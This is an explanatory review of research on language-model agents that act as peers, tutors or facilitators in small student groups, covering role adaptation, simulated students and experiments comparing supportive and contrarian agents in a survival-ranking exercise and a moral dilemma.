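# AI Agents as Peers in Small Learning Groups: Roles, Dominance and Learner Autonomy

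## What does it mean for an AI to be a peer in a learning group?

A peer agent is a computer program that works on a task as a member of a small group of learners. It runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and proposes answers, asks questions and disagrees by text or voice, much as a fellow student would. Researchers usually compare a mixed group, made up of learners and at least one AI agent, with a human-only group doing the same task. This research is part of computer-supported collaborative learning, a field named around 1989 that studies how people learn together through computers.

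There is still little evidence about such groups. In *Computers and Education: Artificial Intelligence*, Ba, Shi and Wu (2026) reviewed 46 empirical studies from 2014 to 2025 that used AI agents of any kind in collaborative learning. Most took place in universities and other post-school settings, typically over text. Even there, agents that take part as group members are a recent development. *Beyond Information Retrieval* (2026), a classroom study of group problem-solving, similarly argues that research on generative AI in education has mostly studied learners individually.

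### Tool, tutor, facilitator, peer

For example, two students, Kevin and Stuart, have ten minutes in a chat to agree on how to rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival. In the exercise, their plane has crashed in the winter woods of northern Minnesota or southern Manitoba, about 20 miles from the nearest town. Kevin wants the compass near the top so that they can walk out. Stuart puts the cigarette lighter first. The third member, Bob, objects that the lighter has no fluid and does not work, and argues for the steel wool, which makes fire with a few sparks.

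Bob, a language model, is wrong. Experts rank the lighter first because it still sparks, and the steel wool second because it catches the spark. They rank the compass eleventh and the map last. Kevin's and Stuart's opinions are invented, but the exercise, the names and Bob's objection come from *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Yan, Jin and colleagues ran the exercise with adults recruited online and did not tell them that a teammate might be an AI.

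The same model could have had a different role in this chat. As a tool, it would have stayed outside the conversation. Kevin might have opened a second window, asked whether an empty lighter still sparks, and decided for himself whether to pass the answer on. As a tutor, it would have led the students towards an answer it already had, perhaps by asking Kevin how he would use a compass without knowing where the plane came down. As a facilitator, it would have managed turns, time and focus and left the content alone, perhaps pointing out that four minutes remained and that Stuart had not yet explained his choice. A peer agent has its own ranking, defends it, and is one of the three members who have to agree.

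A peer has a stake in the answer but no special authority over it. Students have good reason to drop the lighter if a tutor rejects it, but if Bob rejects it, they ought to ask why. It is easier to design an AI peer whose views students are free to reject than to ensure that they feel free to do so, because a model that writes fluently about almost anything can seem like a tutor to them regardless of its instructions.

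Published systems do not always separate these positions. *Cognifying Education* (2025) distinguishes an AI that acts as a "team tutor" or mediator from one that becomes an extra member, but its mediator also clears up misunderstandings, which is tutoring as much as facilitation. Two other systems are more clearly facilitators. The agent in *Human-AI Collaboration Reconfigures Group Regulation from Socially Shared to Hybrid Co-Regulation* (2026) talks with groups about how they coordinate their work and does not give them solutions. The system in *Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (2026) can send messages about the group's process to get students to make sense of the problem together. A peer may also have several roles, such as questioner or challenger, which designers set through the agent's instructions.

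### Why working in a group teaches

A student who explains an idea to someone else has to put the reasons into words, and often finds that one is missing. Kevin can privately favor the compass for as long as he likes, but when he tries to tell Stuart how it would get them to the town, he needs a direction to walk in and doesn't have one. Others also expose missing reasons when they ask about steps the speaker had taken for granted.

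Disagreement goes further because it gives the group two competing explanations to deal with. The psychologist Selma Leitão described this process as a cycle, and *Analytic Frameworks for Assessing Dialogic Argumentation in Online Learning Environments* (Clark, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) sets out the steps. One student gives a position with a reason, and another answers with a counterargument. The first student may then dismiss the objection, concede part of it while keeping the original view, revise the view to account for it, or give the view up. Research on this kind of conflict between learners goes back at least to Doise and Mugny in 1981. *Designing A Computer-Supported Collaborative Learning Situation For Broadening And Deepening Understanding* (2002) reports a later conjecture that resolving the conflict cooperatively could matter most.

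Putting students in a group does not guarantee any of this. Asterhan (2013), in *Epistemic and interpersonal dimensions of peer argumentation*, observes that students often neither criticise nor build on each other's ideas, even when a teacher has told them to argue. Asterhan also describes two attitudes to conflict that are likely to inhibit learning: seeking consensus and arguing to win. In *Learning to argue online*, groups did better than individuals only when they followed a script, a set of prompts that tells members what to contribute and when.

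A third member can therefore help or hinder the other two. If Bob asks Kevin what the compass is for, Kevin has a reason to explain. If Bob has already posted a complete explanation of all twelve items, Kevin has nothing left to explain and can only agree. An agent doesn't risk straining a friendship by asking questions, so Bob may ask what Stuart was too polite to ask. But if an agent queries every message, the others will soon ignore its questions.

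Group size also affects how disagreements play out. If two students both overrate the compass, they have nothing to argue about, and an agent with a different ranking can start an argument that would not otherwise have happened. But suppose Kevin and Stuart already disagree. Alone, they have to argue it out. Once Bob, the agent, sides with Kevin, Stuart is outnumbered and can give way without having heard a better reason.

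### From scripted companions to PeerGPT

The idea of a computer as a fellow learner is older than language models. Pedagogical agents, the simulated characters in teaching software, have played both tutors and co-learners, and researchers called the co-learners learning companions. Yan and colleagues describe this earlier generation as reactive, meaning that the software responded to a learner's actions with hints and feedback in ways its designers had set in advance. This approach suits a maths exercise with a known set of mistakes much better than a three-way conversation, where designers can't predict everything the learners will say.

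Designers who wanted better group discussions therefore tried mostly to influence how the students took part. Some of the tools that Clark and colleagues reviewed showed the group how many words each student had written. One system, ArgueGraph, gave students a questionnaire, plotted their opinions on a graph and paired those who were furthest apart, but it could not argue for a position itself.

Large language models removed that limit because they can produce a relevant objection to a remark that no designer foresaw. *PeerGPT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with children. Its agent ran on GPT-3.5, which later models have long surpassed, but the trial still shows the difference between two of the four positions well because it tested both with the same technology.

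Six children aged 11 and 12 took part in Liu and colleagues' study, three in each of two workshops of about two hours. They designed solutions to urban and environmental problems of the year 2050 by identifying a problem, developing a concept, making a prototype and presenting their work. In each group, the three children and Blue, an agent that spoke through a voice device, took the roles of moderator, designer, engineer and scientist. In the first workshop, Blue was the moderator. It opened each phase, set the speaking order and summed up what the children had said. In the second, it was the engineer and contributed technical ideas, while a 12-year-old boy moderated. Liu and colleagues call Blue a "peer agent" in both workshops, although it was mainly a facilitator in the first.

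As moderator, Blue kept the phases to time reasonably well but had little authority. The children ignored its longer messages, and one boy who had been playing with his stationery asked what they were supposed to be doing. They also talked less freely among themselves and tended to report ideas one by one. When two of them pressed the third to hurry up and speak, he fell silent, and Blue did not step in. As engineer, Blue had more influence on the content. The boy who moderated asked it for advice, repeated its suggestions about new technologies and vertical buildings, and invited the others to respond. This is uptake, in which one member builds on, repeats or endorses what another has said. Uptake of Blue's ideas faded once the children began building their prototype, because Blue could not handle the materials or follow what they were doing with their hands.

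The workshops cannot show which role was better. Each role had one group of three children, so any difference may come from the children themselves, and there was no human-only group or test of learning. Blue produced 129 of the 583 speech segments (22%) in the first workshop, but its share in the second is uncertain because the reported figures do not add up. Liu and colleagues give a total of 612 segments, with 369 from children and 57 from Blue. The trial is better read as a list of things that can go wrong, and several of them, such as slow responses and an inability to see gestures, were limits of the equipment as much as of the role.

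Later projects have applied the idea to school mathematics. They include *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (2026), which involved students in the design process, and *Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning* (2026).

### Four dimensions of a group's argument

To study how an agent affects a discussion, researchers need a way to describe discussions. Yan and colleagues, among others, use the framework that Weinberger and Fischer developed for human learners who argue online, published as *A framework to analyze argumentative knowledge construction in computer-supported collaborative learning* (2006). The invented lines below illustrate its four dimensions in the survival chat.

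| Dimension | What it describes | Invented chat line |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | How much each member contributes, and how evenly | "ok" (Stuart's only message in three minutes) |
| Quality of reasoning | Whether members apply relevant ideas correctly to the problem | "A compass only helps if you know where you are, and we don't." |
| Structure of argument | Whether claims come with reasons and limits | "Canvas should probably be top five, because we need shelter tonight." |
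| Ways of building on others | What members do with each other's ideas | "Kevin's right that we need to signal, but the pistol does that too." |

Participation is the easiest to count. Yan and colleagues measure how evenly members participate with participation equality, which is one minus the Gini coefficient (a standard measure of inequality) of their word counts. A score of 1 means equal shares, but by the ordinary formula, a three-person chat in which one member writes every word still scores 0.33 rather than 0.

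The other three dimensions need human judgement, so coders read each message and give it one code per dimension. For quality of reasoning, they record whether the message applies a concept correctly, misapplies one, relies on everyday intuition, only restates the facts of the case or is off-task. For structure, they record whether a claim has a reason ("grounded"), a hedge ("qualified"), both or neither. For ways of building on others, they record whether the message states the sender's own idea, asks for someone else's, quickly agrees, extends or merges ideas, or challenges them.

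Clark and colleagues use a short exchange between two students to show why one dimension is not enough. Fran thinks that metal and plastic objects in the same room stay at different temperatures because metal conducts heat better. Amy replies, correctly, that everything in the room reaches the same temperature and that conductivity only affects how fast. Fran disagrees, citing an experiment in which metal in hot water was hotter than plastic after 30 seconds, and Amy gives in.

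This is a good argument structurally, with grounded claims, a counterargument and evidence. The coding treats Amy's concession as integration, a way of building on another's idea. Only the reasoning codes show that Amy, who was right, adopted the view of the student who was wrong. Fran also wrote 81 of the 115 words, about 70%, yet the score for participation equality is a fairly high 0.80.

Language models easily produce well-formed claims with reasons attached, so the transcript of a mixed group of learners and AI agents can look better argued simply because an agent wrote part of it. Anyone who scores a mixed group therefore needs to state whose messages the score includes.

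### Learner autonomy

Much of the worry about peer agents concerns learner autonomy, which has two parts. The first is control during the task, meaning that learners set their own goals, do their own reasoning and judge for themselves which ideas to keep. The second is the ability to do similar work later without the agent. Learners can have one without the other. Kevin and Stuart might run their discussion as they please, ask Bob for a full ranking to save time, and be no better prepared for the next problem. They might also follow a strict script that fixes their every step and still become better at arguing.

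*Cognifying Education* claims that two students and an AI often get "better results and more learning" than pairs of students alone, but better results are poor evidence of more learning. Suppose the trio hands in a ranking that matches the experts'. Kevin and Stuart may have worked it out despite Bob's objections, or Bob may have typed the list while they wrote "fine". The ranking would be the same either way, so it doesn't show who did the reasoning or what anyone could do alone.

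The gap between group performance and individual learning exists even without AI. Stegmann, Weinberger and Fischer (2007), in *Facilitating Argumentative Knowledge Construction with Computer-Supported Collaboration Scripts*, put 120 education students into groups of three and gave some groups scripts for building arguments. Students with scripts argued better in the discussions and learned more about argumentation, but they did not learn more about the subject they were discussing. An AI agent can widen the gap by doing all of the group's work itself.

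Testing each learner alone after the discussion is a better check, and Yan and colleagues did so. But their participants ranked the same twelve items again, so someone who only remembers the group's order will do well. To find out what learners can do afterwards, researchers need to give them a new problem with no agent in the chat. To find out who had control during the task, researchers have to use the transcript to see who proposed each idea, who gave reasons for it and who decided to keep it.

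## How does an agent choose its role and change it as the group's needs change?

Designers choose the role of most peer agents and write it into the instructions. An agent might be told, for example, to act as a fellow student who questions what the others propose, and it keeps that role throughout the conversation. Its wording varies between chats because a language model responds to the earlier messages, but its function in the group stays the same. A contrarian agent keeps objecting after the group has found a good answer, and an encouraging one keeps praising a group that has stopped thinking.

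An agent adapts its role when it changes its function in the group in response to something the learners did or failed to do. Researchers often use "adaptive" more loosely. Kawashima, Ayedoun and Tokumaru (2025), in *Multi-Dialogue Agents for Collaborative Learning Support Through Adaptive Opinion Integration*, built agents that work a learner's opinions into the discussion and affirm them, and 91% of their 11 participants reported more motivation to learn. These agents adapt what they say to the learner's opinions, but their role stays the same because they affirm every opinion.

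*Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning* describes a more ambitious design. Before each reply, a classifier assigns the recent chat to one of three phases: framing the task, working on it, or reflecting once progress has stalled. The phase guides the choice among five moves (follow, advance, challenge, summarise or clarify) and adjusts the agent's personality, making it more curious at the start and calmer when the work stalls. Seven experts tried the agent, each playing a student of quadratic equations for about 20 minutes. Two still found it rigid about the order of steps, and one grew anxious when it described itself as "feeling a bit unconcerned". The calm setting may have made it sound indifferent.

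Changing on a schedule is therefore not enough. An agent adapts only if it would have acted differently had the learners acted differently.

### The adaptation loop in a four-turn chat

Suppose Kevin and Stuart are back in the survival exercise, this time with an agent whose role is not fixed. Kevin writes that the compass should come first, so that they can walk out, and the map second. Stuart, silent until now, suggests the lighter, because they could keep it burning all night. Kevin replies that the lighter is empty and therefore useless.

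Stuart is right that the lighter belongs at the top of the list, but it belongs there for its spark rather than for a flame. An agent has to complete six steps to help him.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | In this chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chat | Messages, names, times | A record of who said what to whom | Three messages from Kevin, one from Stuart |
| Estimate stage and state | The record and the task | A stage for the group, a state for each learner | The group is comparing options; Kevin is sure, Stuart hesitant |
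| Detect a problem | Stage and states | A named problem, or none | A half-right idea is about to disappear |
| Choose a role or move | The problem | A function and an addressee | Questioner, to both students |
| Word it | Role, addressee, recent chat | One message | A question about what an empty lighter still does |
| Check the effect | The next messages | More help, less help or a new role | Stuart mentions the spark, so the agent steps back |

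An error at any step carries over into later steps. Doherty, Perkof and colleagues (2025), in *Piecing Together Teamwork*, measured several such errors while building JIA, a facilitator agent for pairs and groups of three students aged 12 to 17. JIA's software transcribes the students' talk and classifies each ten-second segment as one of four states, such as barely interacting, sharing knowledge or being stuck. It classified 62% of segments correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its most common mistake was to misclassify sharing knowledge, often as barely interacting or being stuck. An agent that acts on this mistake will interrupt a group that is doing well.

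Choosing how to help was not much easier. Doherty and colleagues based JIA's suggestions on what human experts had done in each state, but the group's state only weakly predicted the type of help the experts gave, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.30.

The wording also needed a human check. In 17 sessions, an expert screened every message proposed by JIA's language model, the small Mistral 7B. On average, the expert accepted about six messages per session, rejected between five and six, held back three because the timing was wrong and rewrote one. Groups with the screened agent spoke more respectfully than groups without an agent, according to an automatic classifier, but this result does not show how JIA would do without the expert.

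Designers often leave out the last step, checking the effect. One partial exception is the system in *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students*, which keeps a record of each AI peer's understanding of the problem, including typical misconceptions. When a student corrects the peer, the record changes, and so does what the peer can say next. The exception is only partial because the record tracks the peer's supposed learning rather than the student's.

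### Three roles, three moves

For Stuart's half-right idea, the fourth step could lead to quite different messages.

| Role | Possible message | What it may achieve | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourager | "Stuart, fire is a good thought. How would you use the lighter?" | Stuart stays in the conversation | Stuart takes the praise to cover the whole idea and still expects a flame |
| Questioner | "What happens when you flick a lighter with no fluid?" | Both students can work out the spark for themselves | Kevin answers first and Stuart goes quiet again |
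| Challenger | "Kevin, which way would we walk with the compass?" | Kevin has to defend the favourite, and Stuart gets some cover | Aimed at Stuart's mistake instead, it backs up Kevin's dismissal |

The right role depends on which problem the agent puts first. If Stuart's silence matters most, the agent should encourage him. If the misunderstanding about the lighter matters most, asking a question is better. If the main problem is that Kevin is closing the discussion too early, the agent should challenge him. All three problems are present in four short messages, so an agent that detects only one will seem more certain about its role than it should be. A fourth option is to act as a source of knowledge and explain that the lighter still sparks, but this would correct both students at once and leave them nothing to work out.

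### An early learning peer in four modules

One of the first attempts to automate the loop with a large language model used a much simpler rule. *Developing an LLM-Empowered Agent to Enhance Student Collaborative Learning Through Group Discussion* (An, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with four modules. The first stores each message with its author and time. When nobody has written for a minute, the second asks a language model for a suitable response to the conversation, while the third counts each student's messages. A student with no messages is treated as inactive, and the fourth module writes a message that tags that student and asks for a contribution.

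An and colleagues told the model to act as a learning peer, citing earlier evidence that students are less willing to take part when an agent talks like a teacher. The role never changes, but it isn't purely a peer's, because the agent is also supposed to guide students to the correct answer when they disagree.

An and colleagues tested the agent by feeding logged discussions from actual courses to three Chinese models, Qwen and two versions of Ernie, and inspecting the replies without scoring them. Ernie repeated itself to different users. Qwen answered questions directly without offering guidance. The models also often replied to the wrong student. Because the discussions had already ended, no student could respond to the agent, so the test could not show whether tagging a silent student brings that student into the discussion.

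These were 2024 models, and current ones keep track of several speakers far better. But the inactivity rule would fail with any model. Stuart has written one message, so his count is above zero and the system would not intervene when Kevin dismisses his idea.

### Five stages and forty problems

Several of the same researchers then replaced the message count with a detailed theory of what goes wrong in discussions. *LLM-based Collaborative Agents with Pedagogy-guided Interaction Modeling for Timely Instructive Feedback Generation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor agent that moderates the group. This agent is closer to a facilitator than to a peer, but its method of diagnosis would suit either role.

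Yang and colleagues took five stages from the Community of Inquiry, a theoretical framework for online group learning: defining the problem, exploring it, integrating ideas, resolving the problem and reflecting. Each stage has eight typical problems, such as an unclear goal in the first or difficulty reaching consensus in the fourth. After a student's message, the agent outputs the stage, the problem, whether to intervene and, if so, what to write, in that order. Each problem has its own rule for feedback. If the goal is unclear, for example, the agent should get the students to clarify it together.

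Training such an agent takes many labelled discussions, and Yang and colleagues had two sources. The first was DeliData, a collection of chats in which real people solve a puzzle together with no tutor present. A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled them, and four education students checked the labels. For the second source, a version of the same model that had been through further training played the tutor for groups of two to five simulated students, who discussed debate topics for up to 50 turns. Together, the sources gave 773 discussions with about 27,000 messages. (The paper's abstract speaks of 27,000 dialogues, but its own table shows that these are single messages.)

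The final agent is a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It learned from pairs of decisions, each containing the labelled decision for a given moment and a random one from elsewhere in the data. A model trained on such pairs learns to prefer a fitting response to an unrelated one, but it learns less about choosing between two sensible responses, such as encouraging Stuart or questioning him.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent on discussions held back from training. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when the agent misses cases or raises false alarms.

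| Decision | Agent, human chats | GPT-4o, human chats | Agent, simulated chats | GPT-4o, simulated chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to intervene | 69.0 | 50.1 | 66.7 | 49.8 |
| Stage | 56.7 | 28.0 | 58.1 | 21.2 |
| Problem | 50.1 | 12.0 | 44.6 | 6.2 |

The agent clearly outperformed GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is no longer among the strongest, but part of the gap reflects the agent's training on this labelling scheme, which GPT-4o lacked. The agent's own scores matter more for role adaptation than this comparison, and they show that it was still far from reliable at identifying the stage or the problem. Each stage has its own list of problems, so an agent that misidentifies the stage will choose from the wrong list.

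Yang and colleagues also had their agent and GPT-4o each guide simulated students through thirty new topics. The simulated students contributed an average of 12.5 messages each with the agent and 9.0 with GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues interpret the higher average as a sign of engagement. However, GPT-4o intervened more often, and discussions were limited to 50 turns, so each tutor message left one fewer for the students. They also report that discussions moved through the stages more smoothly with their agent, but the models that guided the discussions also identified the stages. None of these tests involved live students, and Yang and colleagues state that they have not validated the agent in classrooms or measured learning.

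### What simulated students can and cannot test

Training on discussions between simulated students helped the agent decide when to intervene in human chats. Without those discussions, its F1 on this task fell from 69.0 to 52.8. Simulated students are much less useful for testing whether an agent's choice of role helps students, because they do not struggle as real students do.

A capable model told to act as a learner who knows only part of the material writes fluent but unreliable student text, because its trained habits of reasoning and helpfulness override the instructions. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this basic difficulty the competence paradox. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that an earlier study of second-language reading found that prompts meant to weaken a model can lower its scores without reliably reproducing learners' mistakes. According to the review *LLM-Based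 Educational Simulation* (2026), simulations based on records of real students' prior learning do better, but teachers who tutored simulated students found their language too complex and their emotional responses missing.

*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, finds that models also tend to give idealised answers and struggle to stay consistent over long periods, which limits how reliably they respond to cumulative instruction. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers specify what a simulated learner can and cannot access and how teaching should change its behaviour.

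In *A Simulation-Based Method for Testing Collaborative Learning Scaffolds*, Wu, Zhang and Lu (2026) had five agents with fixed student roles, including a leader, a supporter and a rebutter, discuss classical Chinese poems under a teacher agent. Instructions to think deeply before speaking made the discussions more varied and less repetitive. But Wu and colleagues assumed that the student agents would follow these instructions strictly. An adaptive agent has to deal with real students, who often do not.

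In the survival chat, a simulated Stuart would probably answer the agent's question in a full sentence, while the real Stuart might type "ok" or nothing at all. A designer who has tested the agent only on simulated students will not know how it responds to a minimal reply or silence, although this is when it most needs to change its approach.

### SAGE: changing the speaker instead of the role

Tran, Dang and Nguyen (2026) worked with real students in *SAGE*. They gave three agents a fixed role each: a process leader, a content expert and a social-emotional specialist. The system adapts by changing which agent speaks, so the help can move from explanation to encouragement without any agent switching roles.

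Four other agents prepare the session. A planner drafts a lesson in stages, an evaluator scores the draft, and an optimiser revises it until the score passes a threshold. An analyst then adds the mistakes students are likely to make, with a hint for each. During the session, a stage manager uses this plan to take the group through the mathematician George Pólya's four steps for solving a problem: understand it, devise a plan, carry out the plan and look back.

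After each message, or a pause of around ten seconds, the three classmate agents each draft a private thought about what they could contribute. A further agent scores the thoughts for relevance, expected impact, urgency, coherence, redundancy and balance of turns, and adjusts the scores for how long each agent has been silent. The agent with the highest-scoring thought speaks only if the score exceeds a set threshold. Thoughts that address a goal or an expected mistake from the plan score higher, so the plan strongly influences which role enters the discussion. A student whose difficulty is not in the plan has to rely on the agents to notice it.

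SAGE's best-known result, its win rate against a baseline system, comes from a test without students. Tran and colleagues generated artificial nine-turn conversations, each designed to test a skill such as spotting a classmate's mistake or giving emotional support. SAGE and the baseline, in which a central controller predicts who should speak next, each wrote a tenth turn. A language model then judged which turn was more effective for teaching, truer to the agent's role and better suited to the context. It chose SAGE's turn in 72.13% of comparisons and the baseline's in 13.92%, and rated the rest as draws.

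The figure therefore reflects one model's judgments of single messages in conversations without students. It cannot measure learning, because nobody read the winning message, responded to it or solved a problem afterwards. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the model's judgments against human ones. In a separate rating of SAGE's turns on a scale of 1 to 10, the lowest average, 6.25, was for remembering who had which role. This weakness matters because the system depends on a division of roles.

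The sessions with real students produced 200 conversations of about 85 turns each, on mathematics problems for the final year of secondary school. Each conversation had one student and three agents, so SAGE has not been shown to adapt to two learners with different needs. Coders classified the agents' contributions using categories from Robert Bales, a social psychologist who studied small groups, and found that the agents mostly kept to their roles. About 52% of the content expert's contributions gave information or direction, while the social-emotional specialist often expressed solidarity or eased tension. Tran and colleagues note that so much direction from the content expert could reduce the learner's autonomy.

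### Does support fade because learners improve?

Tran and colleagues argue that support faded as the students grew more independent. They divided each conversation into thirds and compared the first with the last. Direct guidance fell from 83% to 60% of the content expert's turns. Requests for help, opinions or information fell from 45% to 20% of the student's turns, while friendly or agreeing turns rose from 18% to 45%.

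These changes do not show that the students could do more alone. The coding counts agreement as a sign of confidence, so a student who starts by asking questions and ends by typing "yes, that works" to whatever the content expert proposes would produce the same pattern. If the reported shares refer to the student's own turns, the remaining turns, which include all the student's suggestions, opinions and explanations, made up about 37% at the start and 35% at the end. That share should have grown if the students were becoming more autonomous.

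A simpler explanation is the session's structure. The stage manager moves the group from understanding the problem to looking back on it, and a group looking back at a finished solution needs less direction than one that hasn't started. Bales also expected groups to move from task talk towards social talk over time, with or without a tutor, and Tran and colleagues present the same shift as support for his hypothesis. Their measure of fading counts task talk as cognitive support and most social talk as emotional support, so a group that only followed Bales's pattern would appear to show fading.

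SAGE's published rules also contain no step that reduces help because a student has succeeded. The stage manager monitors progress, so some of the decline may reflect what students achieved, but comparing thirds of a session cannot separate this from the effect of time passing. On the evidence so far, the script moving on explains the decline at least as well as learners' improvement does.

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes CoMeT, a tutor that follows an explicit rule for adjusting its help to the learner's responses. CoMeT is not a peer, and it helps one adult at a time with short Python programs. For each decision that the program depends on, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, CoMeT first asks the learner to decide. If the learner does not make use of the help, it asks again with a specific hint, and then with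 a similar but smaller problem. After three failed attempts, it makes that one decision itself. As soon as the learner makes use of the help, CoMeT returns to the lightest level of support.

CoMeT can therefore increase its support again, which a lesson that only moves forward would not require. Judging when to reduce support was still difficult. Hou and colleagues studied 131 adults who used CoMeT for one task and two other tutors for the other tasks, and examined 515 moments when CoMeT had reduced its help. Only 282 of these came after the learner had answered the tutor's question. At other times, the learner had pasted in a plan or program, said that everything was fine, or written about something else.

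The length or depth of a reply was a poor guide to whether CoMeT should withdraw. When learners had explained the decision, CoMeT later had to settle 30.3% of the decisions that were still open, compared with 20.4% when they had only said that they were fine. After replies about a different decision, it had to settle 65.0%, though this figure is based on just 20 decisions. In the broader comparison, the figure was 40.3% when the reply missed the decision in question and 28.8% when it addressed it. Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether a reply is about the right decision before it withdraws. They did not test what the adults could do later without CoMeT, so the study does not show that even well-timed fading produces lasting learning.

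The judgement is harder in a group because the agent has to decide whose reply counts. If the questioner asks about the empty lighter and Kevin answers that it still sparks, the problem looks solved and the agent can step back, but Stuart may have either understood or stopped reading. This problem doesn't arise in CoMeT or SAGE because each has one learner at a time.

An agent cannot judge when to withdraw its help just by counting students' requests. In a case study in *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (2026), student pairs made similar learning gains although they had used their agent very differently. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) regards the timing of withdrawal as a problem for human teachers too, and suggests putting more effort into teaching students to regulate their own use of AI.

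Students also have to understand why an agent has gone quiet. At the summer camp in *Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students*, when an AI peer that had dominated the conversation fell silent, the children thought it was "stuck" rather than giving them room. One group designed AI peers that withdrew after the learner said "I get it", which at least lets the learner decide when the help ends.

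Researchers could use SAGE's existing logs to test whether its agents respond to learners or follow the script. If the agents respond to learners, students who struggled for longer should have received guidance for longer, and guidance should have returned after a new mistake. If the script drives the change, guidance should have decreased at about the same point for everyone.

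## Which roles help a group to reason and learn?

Changing an agent's role only makes sense if different roles affect a group differently. The best-controlled evidence comes from short chats in which an agent was either supportive or contrarian throughout. On a problem with a known answer, people improved most when the agent was contrarian. It is less clear whether they benefited from the disagreement or simply from the agent's knowledge.

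### Two personas in the survival exercise

Yan and colleagues ran the survival exercise with 212 adults in 92 groups of three, and randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions. In 28 groups, all members were people. The other 64 groups had two people and a GPT-5 agent, which was supportive in half of them and contrarian in the other half. Everyone first ranked the twelve items alone, then had ten minutes to agree on a ranking with the group, and then ranked the items alone again.

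The two agents shared most of their instructions, including the rule for when to write. The supportive agent had to respond warmly, ask the others what they thought, build consensus and disagree only gently. In one example, it agreed with the last speaker and proposed canvas, hand axe, steel wool or lighter, and warm clothes as the top four. The contrarian agent had to challenge or dismiss suggestions, interrupt consensus and assert its own view. It also had to be blunt, "mildly dismissive" and occasionally annoyed. The personas differ in both tone and how much they disagree, and either difference could explain their effects.

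Two people who did not know which condition each message came from coded 3,160 messages for quality of reasoning, structure of argument and ways of building on others. Yan and colleagues then used epistemic network analysis to find which codes tend to occur within a few messages of each other. Suppose Stuart writes that it will be minus 40 tonight, and Kevin answers that insulation therefore matters more than food. The first message restates a fact of the case and the second applies a principle correctly, so the pair strengthens the link between those two codes.

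That link was stronger in groups with either agent than in human-only groups. The groups with different personas differed more in how members treated each other's ideas. With a supportive agent, requests for someone's view occurred more often near messages that extended or merged ideas. With a contrarian agent, new ideas occurred more often near challenges, and claims without reasons occurred more often near claims with reasons.

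However, these patterns describe the whole chat, not just what people wrote. The reported medians imply roughly 2,300 messages from people and 700 from agents, so the 3,160 coded messages almost certainly include the agents' questions and challenges.

### What predicted a better ranking

The individual scores avoid this problem. Yan and colleagues counted how many places each item was from its position in the experts' ranking and added up the twelve distances, so a lower score is better. Swapping the lighter and the compass in an otherwise correct ranking gives a score of 20. A random order scores about 48 on average, and participants averaged 46.1 before the discussion, barely better than chance.

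Afterwards, the average was 43.2 in human-only groups, 37.3 with a supportive agent and 32.5 with a contrarian one. Yan and colleagues also compared the conditions after adjusting for people's first rankings and how they had taken part in the discussion. In this comparison, the contrarian agent had an advantage of 9.7 points over human-only groups (p < 0.001). The supportive agent's advantage was 3.9 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The contrarian condition by itself therefore improved individual rankings, and the supportive condition may have done so.

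The only measure of the discussion that predicted who did well was the share of a person's task-related messages that applied a principle correctly. A share ten percentage points higher went with a score about 1.5 points closer to the experts'. How much a person wrote, how evenly the group shared the talk and how much the person built on others' ideas had no detectable relationship with the score. People who gave reasons for more of their claims did slightly worse, if anything, although this could be chance. People can give reasons for wrong claims, as Fran did in the argument about hot metal.

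Yan and colleagues conclude that agents improve the quality of a group's reasoning, "not by supplying knowledge", but their results are at least as consistent with the simpler explanation that the agents did supply knowledge. The gap between contrarian and human-only groups was 10.7 points before adjusting for reasoning and starting scores, and 9.7 points after. If people had done better mainly because they reasoned better, the adjustment should have removed much more of the gap. They also found no difference in quality of reasoning between the two agent conditions in their network analysis, although the average scores were almost five points apart.

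GPT-5 may well have known much of the right answer, since the exercise and its expert ranking come from a 1987 textbook. An agent that keeps asserting its own view would pass on more of this knowledge than one that goes along with the others, and people who start near chance can gain from almost any correct hint. Bob's mistake about the lighter shows that the contrarian agent did not simply recite the experts' list. But Yan and colleagues do not report how accurate the agents' suggestions were overall, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being challenged from that of being given correct information.

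### A dilemma without an expert answer

If a task has no correct answer, an agent can't simply supply it. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) gave 217 university students such a task. A self-driving car with one passenger cannot stop in time to avoid ten pedestrians. Its software can swerve and kill the passenger, stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or choose at random. The students picked an option and explained their choice, discussed the dilemma for ten minutes in groups of three, and then picked and explained again. In 31 groups all three members were students, while the third member was a supportive agent in 29 groups and a contrarian one in 33. The agents again ran on GPT-5.

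On average, students gave a reason for, or hedged, 86% of their claims in groups with a supportive agent, 77% in groups with a contrarian agent and 76% in human-only groups. Only the groups with a supportive agent differed reliably from the human-only groups (p = 0.028).

This result is modest, partly because the measure counts both explained claims, such as "We should swerve, because otherwise ten people die", and hedged ones, such as "Maybe we should swerve". The supportive agent's style included hedged disagreement, and students may have copied some of its hedging. In the survival exercise, too, groups with a supportive agent stood out for mixing hedged claims with ordinary conversation. The supportive agent made students' claims more careful or better explained, but the measure doesn't distinguish between the two or assess the quality of the reasons.

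Jin and colleagues offer weak evidence for their claim that the contrarian agent broadened the moral perspectives in the discussion. The clearest change in students' wording was a relative increase in words about care, which was already the most common moral theme in every condition. In the network analysis, contrarian groups did not differ overall from human-only groups and kept a similar variety of moral themes, whereas supportive groups concentrated on care and fairness. With either agent, the second half of a discussion stayed closer to the moral themes of the first half. Teachers might welcome this as focus or worry that the group had stopped exploring.

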